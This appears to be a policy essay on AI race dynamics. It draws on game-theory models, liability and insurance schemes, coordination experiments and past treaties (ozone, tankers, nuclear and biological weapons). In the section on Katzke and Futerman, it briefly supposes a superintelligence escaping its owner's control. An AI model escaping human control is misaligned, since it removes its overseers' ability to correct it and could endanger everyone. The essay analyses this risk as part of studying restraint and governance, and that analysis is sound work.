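In RAND's model, a country can't reduce the danger by slowing down while its rival races. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses leaves its rival in front and in control of how dangerous the technology becomes. A disaster would ruin the rival too, so the rival has a reason to slow down.

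Both firms can prefer a slower pace even if the risk of disaster from racing isn't enormous. Suppose their profits grow by 20 per cent a year if they race and by 10 per cent if they advance only as fast as safety does. They would prefer the slower pace if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 10 per cent a year. They may still race, because racing can remain an equilibrium too.

Fudenberg and Koh find that this kind of restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product. The longer a capability stays hidden, the further a firm can get ahead before its rival responds. A rule that made developers disclose their most capable internal systems could support restraint without limiting how fast they develop AI.

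### Is winning worth the risk?

The case for restraint can also start from the beliefs of people who want to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take up the view that the United States must build superintelligence before its adversaries do. They identify two assumptions behind it. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and act mainly to protect their own survival. They accept both for the sake of argument and draw three consequences:

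1. If superintelligence would defeat a nuclear power, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack data centres or chip factories before it was finished, perhaps judging that a limited attack wouldn't start a full nuclear war.
2. A system able to overcome the world's strongest armed forces would also endanger its owner if it escaped control. To give a decisive advantage, its abilities would have to grow very quickly, which is when control would be hardest.
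3. If the United States kept control, whoever directed the system would have extraordinary power at home. A project meant to protect democracy could end it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, a kind of coordination game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They recommend inspections, and think a superintelligence project would be easy enough to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI for inspections to work.

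Each consequence changes a different part of the payoff table. An attack on whoever races would penalize racing, although war would also hurt the attacker. All sides share the risk of losing control. The threat to democracy lowers the value of winning, but perhaps not for the president or company head who would hold the power. Such a leader could accept the argument about democracy and still want to win.

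Others reply that a lead is worth the risk. Hunter Ash thinks so unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him on the danger of a rival that builds in secret. His argument holds even if the race is a trust dilemma, because in a trust dilemma it is still best to race against a rival that won't stop. To answer him, Katzke and Futerman need inspections that could find a secret project in time.

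Another reply does not assume a sudden military advantage. A RAND report describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which a country uses AI widely, reinvests the gains and pulls further ahead until its rivals can't catch up. A country might race for this reason without expecting a machine that could defeat a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker against this kind of race, because a gradual economic lead gives rivals less reason to attack and leaves more time to solve control problems.

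Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the winner of a race may not gain a decisive advantage, that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, and that international cooperation is a viable alternative. They conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest. That follows only if a country can get others to cooperate, which it can't decide alone. Even if it can't, a country that doubts winning would bring a decisive advantage sees less to gain from racing.

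### Liability and insurance

A developer that races puts others at risk without paying for it. Liability would make it compensate anyone it harmed. Suppose the players in RAND's table are two companies, and rushed development has a 4 per cent chance of causing each of them a loss of 100, so c is 4. With liability, a company that races alone must compensate its rival for any loss. If both race, they are equally responsible and their payments cancel out.

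| With full liability, c = 4 | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 4, 0 |
| **Developer 1 races** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

Each company now does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Compensation for the harm a racing rival causes raises the careful company's payoff from 0 to 4. Liability can therefore end the race completely, unlike a higher estimate of the shared risk.

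This works only if the racing company can pay 100. If it owns 8, the careful company can expect compensation worth 4 per cent of 8, or 0.32. That is less than the 2 that racing brings, so both may race again. The racing company would need assets of more than 50 for the threat of liability to end joint racing. A larger harm doesn't strengthen the threat, because a company that would be bankrupt after losing 100 is no worse off owing 1,000. No court could collect anything after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

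One of Gan's scenarios resembles perfect liability, though Gan doesn't present it that way. In it, each lab takes into account all the hazard that its own research adds, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 per cent. The scenario includes only what the other labs would lose, so liability to the public would give a lab more reason to slow down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment even when extinction is possible. A developer about to release a system can't tell whether a failure of control would cause a limited disaster, after which courts would still work, or extinction. Fear of paying for the limited disaster can therefore discourage a release that might lead to extinction.

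Fear of lawsuits deters a developer only if it has enough to lose. A developer that owns 8 units of wealth and would gain 2 by joining the race will stay out only if it expects a more than one-in-four chance of a disaster that takes everything it has but leaves the courts working. A developer that thinks its system will either work or kill everyone has little reason to worry about lawsuits.

Compulsory insurance deals with part of this problem because the company pays before anything goes wrong. An insurer covering a 4 per cent chance of a loss of 100 would charge at least 4, which a company with assets of only 8 could still pay. But the insurer has to know which companies are racing, because if it charges careful and careless companies the same, the premium gives neither a reason to slow down, and insured companies may take more risks. The insurer must also be able to pay claims, and a disaster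 that ruined many countries could bankrupt it.

A government could charge labs for the risk itself, even if nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a scheme in which labs share computing power and data through an intermediary, the "matchmaker". They pay a fee that covers the additional risk of catastrophe from the faster progress that sharing allows. A lab that bypasses the matchmaker loses access to future deals. The paper assumes that labs would find it costly to arrange and check such deals themselves, and that sharing is worth much more to them than the fee. It warns that the scheme must start before progress becomes too fast.

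### Which of these changes need an enforcer

An agreement to share technology can be self-enforcing, because each side can respond to a breach by ending the exchange or resuming the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also hold back without a government, as long as they can see each other's progress. If they hide it, someone may have to compel disclosure. Sharing evidence about risk may also require compelled disclosure. Scientists can assess the evidence without punishing anyone, but they need access to companies' systems, and Abraham and colleagues think the United States and China would also have to verify each other's activities.

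Profit sharing usually needs an enforcer, since the winner will be reluctant to pay. A court could order a company to keep its promise, but it might have little power over the owner of a superintelligence. Rival companies could avoid some of this difficulty by exchanging shares before anyone wins. Each would then own part of the other and would need only ordinary company law to protect its stake. Governments have no similar way to share military power.

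Reducing the number of developers in the race requires an authority that can approve mergers and keep new developers from replacing the ones that merged. Liability depends on courts, and compulsory insurance depends on a regulator that can stop an uninsured company from operating. These powers are strongest within one country. An American court can make OpenAI pay for harm it causes Anthropic, but it would struggle to collect damages from a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States.

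## Experiments on penalties, rules and expectations

When a game has several equilibria, theory alone is often not enough to predict which one people will end up in, or whether they can move from a bad one to a good one. Economists and legal scholars have studied these questions in laboratory experiments, where they can change a reward, a penalty or an announcement while holding everything else constant. Most of the players were students, but some of the games closely resemble RAND's table.

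### Getting out of a bad equilibrium

*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) put students in Barcelona and Cleveland into groups of four "employees". In each of 30 rounds, every employee chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and lost 5 points for each hour. Everyone in the group then received a bonus for each hour worked by the employee who had worked least, so if one employee chose 0 hours, nobody received a bonus. RAND's shared risk cost works in a similar way, because it arises even if only one country races.

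Suppose all four employees have been idle and one considers working ten hours. If any of the others stays idle, that employee loses 50 points. If all three follow, the gain depends on the bonus.

| Bonus per hour | Gain if the others follow | Loss if they don't | Chance of the others following that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| 8 | 30 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
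| 14 | 90 | 50 | 36% |

(For the highest bonus, Brandts and Cooper give a chance of 5 in 11, but their payoffs imply 5 in 14.)

Raising the bonus here has the same effect as raising the shared risk cost in RAND's coordination game. People need less trust in one another before they try, but joint failure remains an equilibrium. The experiment therefore gives some idea of whether higher shared stakes are enough to get people out of such an equilibrium.

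The bonus was 6 for the first ten rounds. By the tenth, 45 of the 58 groups had at least one idle member, and in 26 of them all four were idle. Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus for 38 of these 45 groups. Ten rounds later, everyone was working the full 40 hours in 15 of the 38. Groups whose bonus stayed at 6 didn't improve, so the higher bonus helped. But 11 of the 38 groups still had an idle member, although each member had a table showing how much more they could all earn.

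The size of the increase didn't seem to matter. Of the stuck groups, 8 of 14 reached full effort when the bonus rose to 8 or 10, compared with 7 of 24 when it rose to 14. These numbers are too small to show that a larger bonus works less well, and Brandts and Cooper can only speculate about the poor result at 14. They think the increase worked mainly as a signal, because all four employees learned at the same moment that the others also had a new reason to try. Groups tended to do better when several members raised their effort sharply in response, although this relationship falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

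Fear of an AI catastrophe could grow for years without creating such a moment. A regulator could create one by setting a date when a rule takes effect for every developer, even if the penalty for breaking it is modest.

Employees could also see how many hours each of the others had worked, but not whose hours they were. In related sessions, Brandts and Cooper showed employees only the lowest number of hours, and far fewer groups recovered. If three people work 40 hours and the fourth does nothing, the lowest number is still zero, so nobody learns that the others are trying. AI developers face the same difficulty if they slow down without letting their rivals check.

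Group size also matters. Brandts and Cooper cite earlier experiments in which all seven groups of 14 to 16 people had fallen to the lowest level of effort by the tenth round, while pairs almost always reached the highest. These results are encouraging if only the United States and China need to agree, but less so if every company that could build a dangerous system has to take part.

The manager in this experiment had a weak tool because the bonus depended only on the lowest effort in the group. A manager who could check each person's hours could pay each employee 6 points per hour worked, whatever the others did. An hour costs the employee only 5 points, so each would gain by working, and joint idleness would no longer be an equilibrium. An enforcer that can tell which developer is racing can likewise penalise it, rather than offering a reward that everyone loses if anyone races.

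### What happens when the incentive ends

In theory, an enforcer can leave a coordination game once everyone is holding back. Brandts and Cooper tested something similar by cutting the bonus from 14 back to 6 for ten groups. By then, eight of the groups had risen above the lowest level of effort. Four of those eight kept the level they had reached or returned to it after a lapse. In the other four, someone lowered their effort, others responded by doing the same, and the group's effort declined. Average effort fell sharply but stayed above its starting level.

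Groups whose bonus fell only from 14 to 10 did better, and their average effort rose. An enforcer that wants its effect to last may therefore do better to withdraw in stages.

Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007), in *Solving coordination failure with “all-or-none” group-level incentives*, had less success. They waited until groups were stuck at low effort and then introduced temporary rewards or penalties, some large and some tiny. All of them improved coordination while they lasted, but groups tended to return to low effort afterwards. The results may differ because Hamman and colleagues used flat sums, whereas Brandts and Cooper's bonus grew with every extra hour from the slowest employee. In any case, it would be risky to abolish an AI regulator just because developers had behaved well under it for a few years.

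### Punishment by other players

In theory, restraint is less likely to outlast enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma. A public-goods game is a version of this dilemma for larger groups, in which each person can keep some money or put it into a fund that benefits everyone.

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play such a game in groups of four. Each received 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the fund paid each member 0.4 tokens. If all four gave everything, each ended up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gave anything. But someone who gave nothing while the other three gave everything got 44. Keeping all 20 tokens earned a player 12 more than giving them all to the fund, whatever the others did.

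In ten of the 20 rounds, players could also punish each other by anonymously assigning penalty points after seeing what each member had contributed. Each point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. If each of the three contributors spent 1 token on punishing the person who had kept everything, that person's earnings fell from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing.

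A purely selfish player would never pay to punish a stranger. Everyone could therefore ignore the threat, and punishment should have made no difference. Here is what players contributed out of their 20 tokens:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round, average | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, average | 7.5 | 17.0 |
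| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, more than four in five players gave everything in the last round with punishment. When punishment became available halfway through a session, contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone had used it. When Fehr and Gächter took it away, contributions fell just as quickly. This fits the prediction that, in a prisoner's dilemma, the enforcer has to stay in place.

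The result also bears on whether a threat is credible. In Basu's game, an enforcer who decides what to do after seeing a violation prefers not to act. Fehr and Gächter's players were in much the same position, yet many of them punished, even in the last round, when changing others' behavior could no longer benefit them. The further someone's contribution fell below the group's average, the more punishment points that person received. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free-riders, and suggest that such emotions make threats credible.

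Unlike Han and colleagues' simulated developers, which punish because their rules require it, these students chose to punish at their own expense. Companies might not do the same, since a chief executive who sacrificed a product launch to punish a rival would have to explain it to investors. The students could also punish cheaply, and they always knew who had contributed what. A government that suspected a foreign AI project of breaking a treaty would have neither advantage.

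An official enforcer may also weaken this kind of punishment. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* describes a 2010 public-goods experiment in which players punished one another when there was no law, but did so less when there were also legal penalties. Mild laws were still worthwhile, because more people complied and enforcement cost less. Chip makers that would otherwise boycott an unsafe developer might likewise leave the matter to a new regulator. That could still be an improvement, unless the regulator failed to act.

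### An announcement with no penalty

Even without a penalty, a law may influence people by announcing what they should do. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tried to isolate this effect with a game in which two people want to avoid a clash but disagree about who should give way. If one insists and the other gives way, the first gets $2 and the second gets nothing. If both give way, each gets $1. If both insist, each loses $1.

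The 103 participants were undergraduates. Eight served as leaders, and the others played about nine rounds, each with a new anonymous partner. In some sessions, a spinner or a leader publicly indicated before each round which player should insist and which should give way. Players could ignore this.

| Source of the announcement | Players choosing the indicated action |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| A spinner | 65% |
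| A leader chosen at random | 74% |
| A leader chosen for a high quiz score | 76% |

In the sessions without an announcement, McAdams and Nadler counted how many players happened to choose what an announcement would have indicated, so the 51 per cent is about what chance would produce.

Even a spinner influenced players, although everyone could see that it had no wisdom or authority. The leader with the high quiz score had more influence than the spinner, but not detectably more than a leader picked at random. Players also rated partners who followed the announcement as fairer than those who didn't, and particularly disliked partners who insisted after being told to give way.

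This resembles the dispute between a leading AI developer and a laggard over the terms of a freeze, which a respected mediator might settle by choosing one side's terms. If partners choose independently, 76 per cent compliance means that the two reach the announced outcome only about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent without an announcement.

McAdams and Nadler also explain when this can't work. If one player values the prize highly enough, or expects to lose little in a clash, that player does best by insisting, whatever the other does, so an announcement has no more effect than the crown in Myerson's second game. A government convinced that it would win an AI race safely would be such a player.

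They also describe an experiment by Bohnet and Cooter (2001) that is closer to the situation of two developers who would both rather slow down. Players chose between a cautious option and one that paid everyone more if everyone chose it. Bohnet and Cooter raised the payoff from the cautious option by 20 cents but added a 10 per cent chance of a 200-cent punishment for choosing it, so its expected payoff stayed the same. Yet significantly more players chose the option that was best for the group.

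The penalty may have led players to expect better behaviour from one another. McAdams and Nadler point out that some players may instead have avoided the gamble simply because they disliked it, or may have inferred from the word "punished" in the instructions what the experimenters wanted. If the penalty did change expectations, adding up the expected fines would underestimate what a law against racing can do.

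### Weak penalties that people choose for themselves

Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*, studied penalties too small to make cooperation profitable. McAdams and Nadler describe an earlier version of the experiment, in which people in groups of three each decided whether to contribute money to a public good or keep it. Keeping it was always more profitable, even under the "mild law", which imposed a small penalty on anyone who did so.

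*Why People Obey the Law* (2002), a working paper by Tyran and Feld, reports that a mild penalty made little difference when the experimenters imposed it. When a majority of the group voted for the same penalty, contributions were three times as high as when it was imposed or when there was no penalty. Severe penalties deterred free-riding almost perfectly, so they didn't depend on goodwill.

Tyran and Feld found that a vote for the mild law led people to expect cooperation, and that people tended to obey if they expected many others to. McAdams and Nadler suggest that some players didn't care only about money and were willing to contribute if others did, but didn't want to be exploited. For them, the game was a coordination game, and they could learn from the vote that others were also willing to contribute. Someone who planned to keep the money would seem to have little reason to vote for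 a penalty on doing so.

That signal isn't entirely reliable. If the vote persuades other people to contribute, a selfish player may gain by voting for the law, breaking it and paying the small penalty. AI companies could do the same by publicly supporting a weak safety rule that they expected to restrain mainly their rivals. Their support would be more convincing if breaking the rule would clearly hurt them, for instance because the rule gave inspectors immediate access to their systems.

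The experiment still gives reason for caution about rules imposed from outside. The same small fine might have more effect if the leading developers had first publicly agreed to it, because each would learn something about the others.

People outside the laboratory also respond to their chance of getting caught. In a large field experiment, Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler varied the letters sent to people who might be evading their television licence fee (*Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*). Receiving any letter substantially increased compliance. Adding a threat that stressed the high risk of detection deterred evasion further, but adding a moral appeal or information about other people's behaviour did not increase compliance overall.

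Information about others may have mattered so little here, when expectations mattered so much to Tyran and Feld's players, because someone who pays for a television licence loses almost nothing if a neighbour evades the fee. A developer that slows down while its rival races could lose its market, so it has a much stronger reason to care what the rival will do. The letters are better evidence about the value of visible inspections. A regulator that quietly improves its chance of catching violations may deter few people until they hear about it.

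### From students to AI developers

These experiments paid players little. Brandts and Cooper paid one dollar or euro for every 500 points. When a group went from no effort to full effort, each member earned an extra 8 cents per round with a bonus of 6, and 72 cents with a bonus of 14. Players may follow a spinner or punish out of anger more readily when it costs them so little. The effect of seeing what others do might carry over better to AI developers, since a developer with billions at stake has even more reason to find out whether its rivals are really slowing down.

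The students in these experiments also decided for themselves, while companies and governments have to deal with competing internal pressures. At an AI company, the chief executive might want to hold back while investors want growth, and engineers might leave for a rival that is still racing. A government has to deal with its army, its legislature and perhaps an election. These pressures can make an organisation more consistent than a student, but they can also stop it from responding to a signal that everyone inside it understands.

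Misplaced trust also did little harm in these games. An employee who worked 40 hours while a colleague did nothing lost 200 points, or 40 cents, and could stop in the next round, so groups had room to experiment with trust. A state that holds back while its rival secretly builds a superintelligence might not get another chance. None of the games included a catastrophe that could permanently end everyone's earnings, so they can't show how people behave when they fear one.

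Researchers can simulate a catastrophe, but simulated players don't always behave like people. Brandts and Cooper compared their results with three models of how people make mistakes and learn, one of which included players who look ahead. None of the models reproduced the strong response to a higher bonus. Simulated employees who didn't respond at once tended to keep their effort low and bring the group's effort down too, while real employees who were slow to respond often caught up over the next few rounds.

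Han and colleagues use a different model of AI races, but the developers in it also tend to copy whatever has done well in the past. If real developers can recognise a chance to escape a race and act on it together, such simulations may underestimate how well developers can coordinate. They may also overestimate how well enforcement works, because the simulated punishers never become too afraid to punish.

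Researchers can also use language models as the players and repeat a race many times under different fines or inspection rates. *GT-HarmBench* provides such scenarios. But a model may have learned the standard answer to the prisoner's dilemma from its training text, and it has no investors to satisfy or territory to defend. Its choices are better evidence about what an AI agent would do in a race than about what OpenAI or the Chinese government would do.

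*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is closer to the subject, because its game includes a risk of disaster. As its title indicates, falling behind pushes players toward unsafe development. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two sides are nearly level. Both findings could apply to a company that has just lost a narrow lead, so a regulator with few inspectors might pay particular attention to developers that have recently slipped from first place to second.

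## What earlier treaties and safety rules achieved

Professional ice hockey players once had a similar problem to AI developers who would each slow down if the others did. For decades, most players in the National Hockey League, North America's top league, skated without helmets. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes Newsweek's explanation from 1969, after a stick injured the brain of the Boston player Teddy Green. Players were vain or feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet but said he didn't "because the other guys don't". He thought that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. According to Taipei Times (2005), players almost always vote for such a rule when the ballot is secret.

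Fear of injury didn't solve the problem of hockey players going without helmets. After seeing what had happened to Green, Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet, whatever anyone said, but Schelling points out that people who watched Boston on television knew he still played without one.

In 1979 the league made helmets compulsory for anyone who signed a first contract from then on. Under its present rules, a player who loses his helmet and plays on without it can get a two-minute penalty. The rule works because a referee can see a bare head at once, and because a player who obeys no longer gives his opponents an advantage. By the argument against outside enforcement, it should have failed, since two minutes off the ice is minor compared with a brain injury. But most players had already started to wear helmets by 1979, so the rule partly completed a change they had begun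 by copying one another.

A helmet protects its wearer even if nobody else has one, but other kinds of restraint help only when enough people join in. Schelling asks how small a group could gain by holding back while everyone else carried on. If enough whalers hunt without limit, those who hold back cannot gain, however many they are. AI developers may be closer to the whalers, because if the danger comes from whichever company is fastest, four careful companies out of five may achieve very little.

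### The dispute over compliance

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that governments generally try to keep their treaties, even though no higher authority enforces them. They admit that nobody can prove this by counting cases of compliance. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it isn't clear how many acts of compliance to count for the borders it respected.

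Their reasons for the assumption are mostly about how governments work. A ministry saves effort by following a settled rule instead of repeatedly recalculating its interests, and an official who wants to break the rule has to persuade colleagues who don't. No state has to sign a treaty that goes against its interests. Negotiations take years and involve many departments, which may change what a government believes its interests are. Officials also feel obliged to keep a promise.

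Chayes and Chayes think states that fail to comply with a treaty usually do so because its wording is vague, they lack money or skilled staff, or economic or social conditions change in ways the government can't control. They therefore favour openness, advice and financial help over sanctions, which are expensive, hard to organise and often ineffective.

A treaty can also give an act worse consequences for the state that commits it, even without a court. Chayes and Chayes cite the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. If the Soviet Union had built such a defence without a treaty, the United States would have made some military or political move in reply. Building it in breach of the treaty, they argue, would have provoked a hostile reaction across the board and endangered cooperation for years. In RAND's payoff table, this would count as a penalty for racing.

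Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that good compliance is little evidence of whether enforcement matters. They imagine a school district whose orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than those in a better-funded district but make as few mistakes, because they have switched to easier music. A school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, but hasn't noticed the switch, concludes that rehearsals are useless. States can likewise choose treaties that are easy for them to keep.

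To allow for this, Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and each threatens to raise its own again if the other cheats. For a cut of 5 per cent, a threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to prevent cheating. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. Even a threat to retaliate for ever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

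Several famous arms treaties were shallow by this measure. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the Americans were building none, and it let the Soviets finish those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Later treaties cut much deeper. START reduced strategic nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent, and it contained no punishment for violations. But Downs and colleagues doubt that this counts as deep cooperation, because the Soviet government whose plans it would have changed was disappearing, and the government that replaced it wanted something different.

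Trade supports their case better. Under the old world trade agreement, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once in its history. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where members can block retaliation only by a unanimous vote. Downs and colleagues think the deeper cuts would have been impossible without this stronger enforcement. But the enforcement has proved fragile. The United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear appeals, so a government that loses a case can stall the ruling by appealing.

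A treaty can fail even when its members comply with it. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the international whaling agreement kept fully to their quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high.

An AI treaty that required companies to run tests they already run would have an excellent compliance record. A joint slowdown would require each side to give up something it badly wants, so the record of compliance with easier treaties is weak evidence that states would keep to it.

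### The ozone treaty

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States had already banned CFCs in most sprays, and its largest CFC producer expected to sell substitutes. China and India had done little to cause the problem and wanted cheap refrigerators.

To press other countries to join, members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with them in CFCs and in products that contained CFCs. To encourage poorer countries to join, the treaty gave them more time to switch to other chemicals, and from 1990 a fund paid the extra costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

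A treaty's trade restrictions put more pressure on outsiders as more countries join. Suppose a country gains 3 by staying outside and using CFCs freely, but loses 0.1 for each member that refuses to trade with it. With 20 members it loses 2 and stays outside, but with 40 it loses 4 and joins. This reverses the usual difficulty with self-enforcing treaties, where each new member makes staying out more tempting for the others. Once membership is large enough, a country benefits from joining even if it places no value on the ozone layer.

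Downs and colleagues consider the protocol shallow. They cite the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that it recorded cuts that polluters were willing to make voluntarily. They add that most of the cuts came before governments had ratified it. This may be right about the first agreement, which required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs. But governments later agreed to end production for almost all uses, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. China and India probably would not have done this on the same timetable without the money.

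The later record therefore supports both sides of the dispute. The fund helped countries that lacked the means to comply, as Chayes and Chayes recommend, while the trade restrictions punished countries that stayed out. Good substitutes, which neither theory accounts for, also made the cuts much cheaper.

Cheating on the Montreal Protocol is hard to hide because CFCs collect in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted against illegal producers. AI models leave no such evidence in the air. The protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty may be easier to imitate, since a few countries control the equipment for making advanced chips and could refuse to supply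 anyone who stayed outside an AI agreement. That refusal would have less effect on China if it could make enough good chips itself.

### Oil tankers

Tankers used to wash their tanks with sea water and pump the oily mixture overboard. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, explains that about 0.4 per cent of the cargo stuck to the tanks, which amounted to 400 tons a voyage for an average tanker. Tankers put a million tons or more of oil into the sea this way each year, about twice as much as came from accidents.

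Countries first tried to limit how much oil tanker captains could discharge. Mitchell describes limits that forbade discharging any visible oil within 50 miles of a coast, or more than 60 litres per mile further out. A ship could also discharge no more than one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity on a voyage, which for the average tanker was less than 7 tons instead of 400. Oil companies supported these limits, partly because they owned the cargo and wanted shipping firms to stop throwing it away. By Mitchell's figures, careful operation could save $17,000 of oil per voyage.

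Limits on discharging oil at sea were hard to enforce because captains discharged it far from witnesses. Aircraft might spot a slick, but someone still had to trace it to a ship. For discharges beyond the coastal zone, only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute, and it might prefer to protect its shipping industry. Downs and colleagues report that from 1954 to 1978, discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit.

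An equipment rule that governments added in 1978 required new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, so that it never touched the oil, and required many to wash their cargo tanks with crude oil instead of sea water. The separate tanks cost about $5 million per ship and added $1,500 to each voyage, with no benefit to the owner. Most shipping countries objected and accepted the rule largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

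Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, finds that tanker owners complied far more with the equipment rule, which they had opposed, than with the limits on oil discharges. Both rules gave owners strong economic reasons to cheat, and both applied to the same countries over the same years, so the difference must come from the rules themselves. This is unusually good evidence, because studies of treaties can rarely hold so much constant.

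An inspector in any port can see whether a ship has separate ballast tanks, and the port can detain a ship that lacks them until it no longer threatens the sea. Detention costs the owner about $20,000 a day, so it would take 250 days to equal the cost of the tanks. The owner gains nothing by waiting, though, because it would have to pay for the tanks as well as the lost days. In a separate article, Mitchell (1994) describes the rules as having coerced compliance by preventing most violations.

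Chayes and Chayes's allies treat the tankers as a model of how better design and openness can succeed with little punishment. Downs and colleagues answer that the threat of detention made openness useful. Mitchell's comparison fits both readings, since the new rule made violations easier both to see and to punish. It also gave the job of punishing to ports, which lose little by detaining a foreign ship and so, in Basu's terms, had a better reason to act.

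### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five states may keep nuclear weapons and all other members promise not to acquire them. In return, those members get help with civilian nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours will not acquire nuclear weapons either. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material and monitor it with seals and cameras. If material is missing, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

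Nearly all the treaty's members have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. But many of them never wanted a bomb, so the treaty, like the early missile agreements, required little of them that they wouldn't have done anyway. Countries that did want one provide better evidence of whether the treaty changed behavior.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs while outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As the Cold War ended and the fighting on its borders died down, its government decided the bombs were no longer worth the isolation they brought. It dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. Inspectors visited the old sites, went through years of production records and compared the uranium the plants should have produced with the uranium they could find. They found no sign that South Africa had kept any back.

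The safeguards made South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons believable to other countries, though they depended on the government's willingness to open its files. They didn't cause the decision, which followed a change in what the government wanted.

Iraq was a member from the start and accepted regular inspections. In practice, inspectors at the time checked only the material and buildings that a government declared. Iraq ran a secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the same site that the inspectors visited. The inspectors learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them test for traces of nuclear material at undeclared places, but it applies only in countries that accept it.

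Inspectors detected North Korea's violations, but other states failed to stop it from getting a bomb. In 1992, inspectors found that plutonium samples didn't match the government's account. After a decade of talks and broken agreements, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Fred Iklé's classic article *After Detection—What?*, which Downs and colleagues mention, argues that exposing a violation matters mainly because of how other states react.

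Both governments put a very high value on the prize and deliberately broke the rules. Neither had misunderstood the rules or lacked the means to follow them, so the usual causes of violations that Chayes and Chayes identify don't explain these cases.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

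President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, so the Biological Weapons Convention required little of the United States. It required much more of the Soviet Union, which signed it and then expanded its own programme under cover of civilian research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and Russia's president admitted the programme's existence only in 1992.

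The convention permits research for defence without saying exactly how much, which is the kind of vague wording Chayes and Chayes would expect. But vague wording can't explain why a country produced anthrax for use in weapons. This case fits Downs and colleagues' argument almost perfectly, because the side that kept its promise gave up little by doing so, much less than the side that broke its promise would have.

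The case is also relevant to conflicts that continue because of mistrust. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after moving to the United States that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still secretly making such weapons. If Soviet leaders believed the same, the American decision to stop gave them no reason to stop too, because they could not check it.

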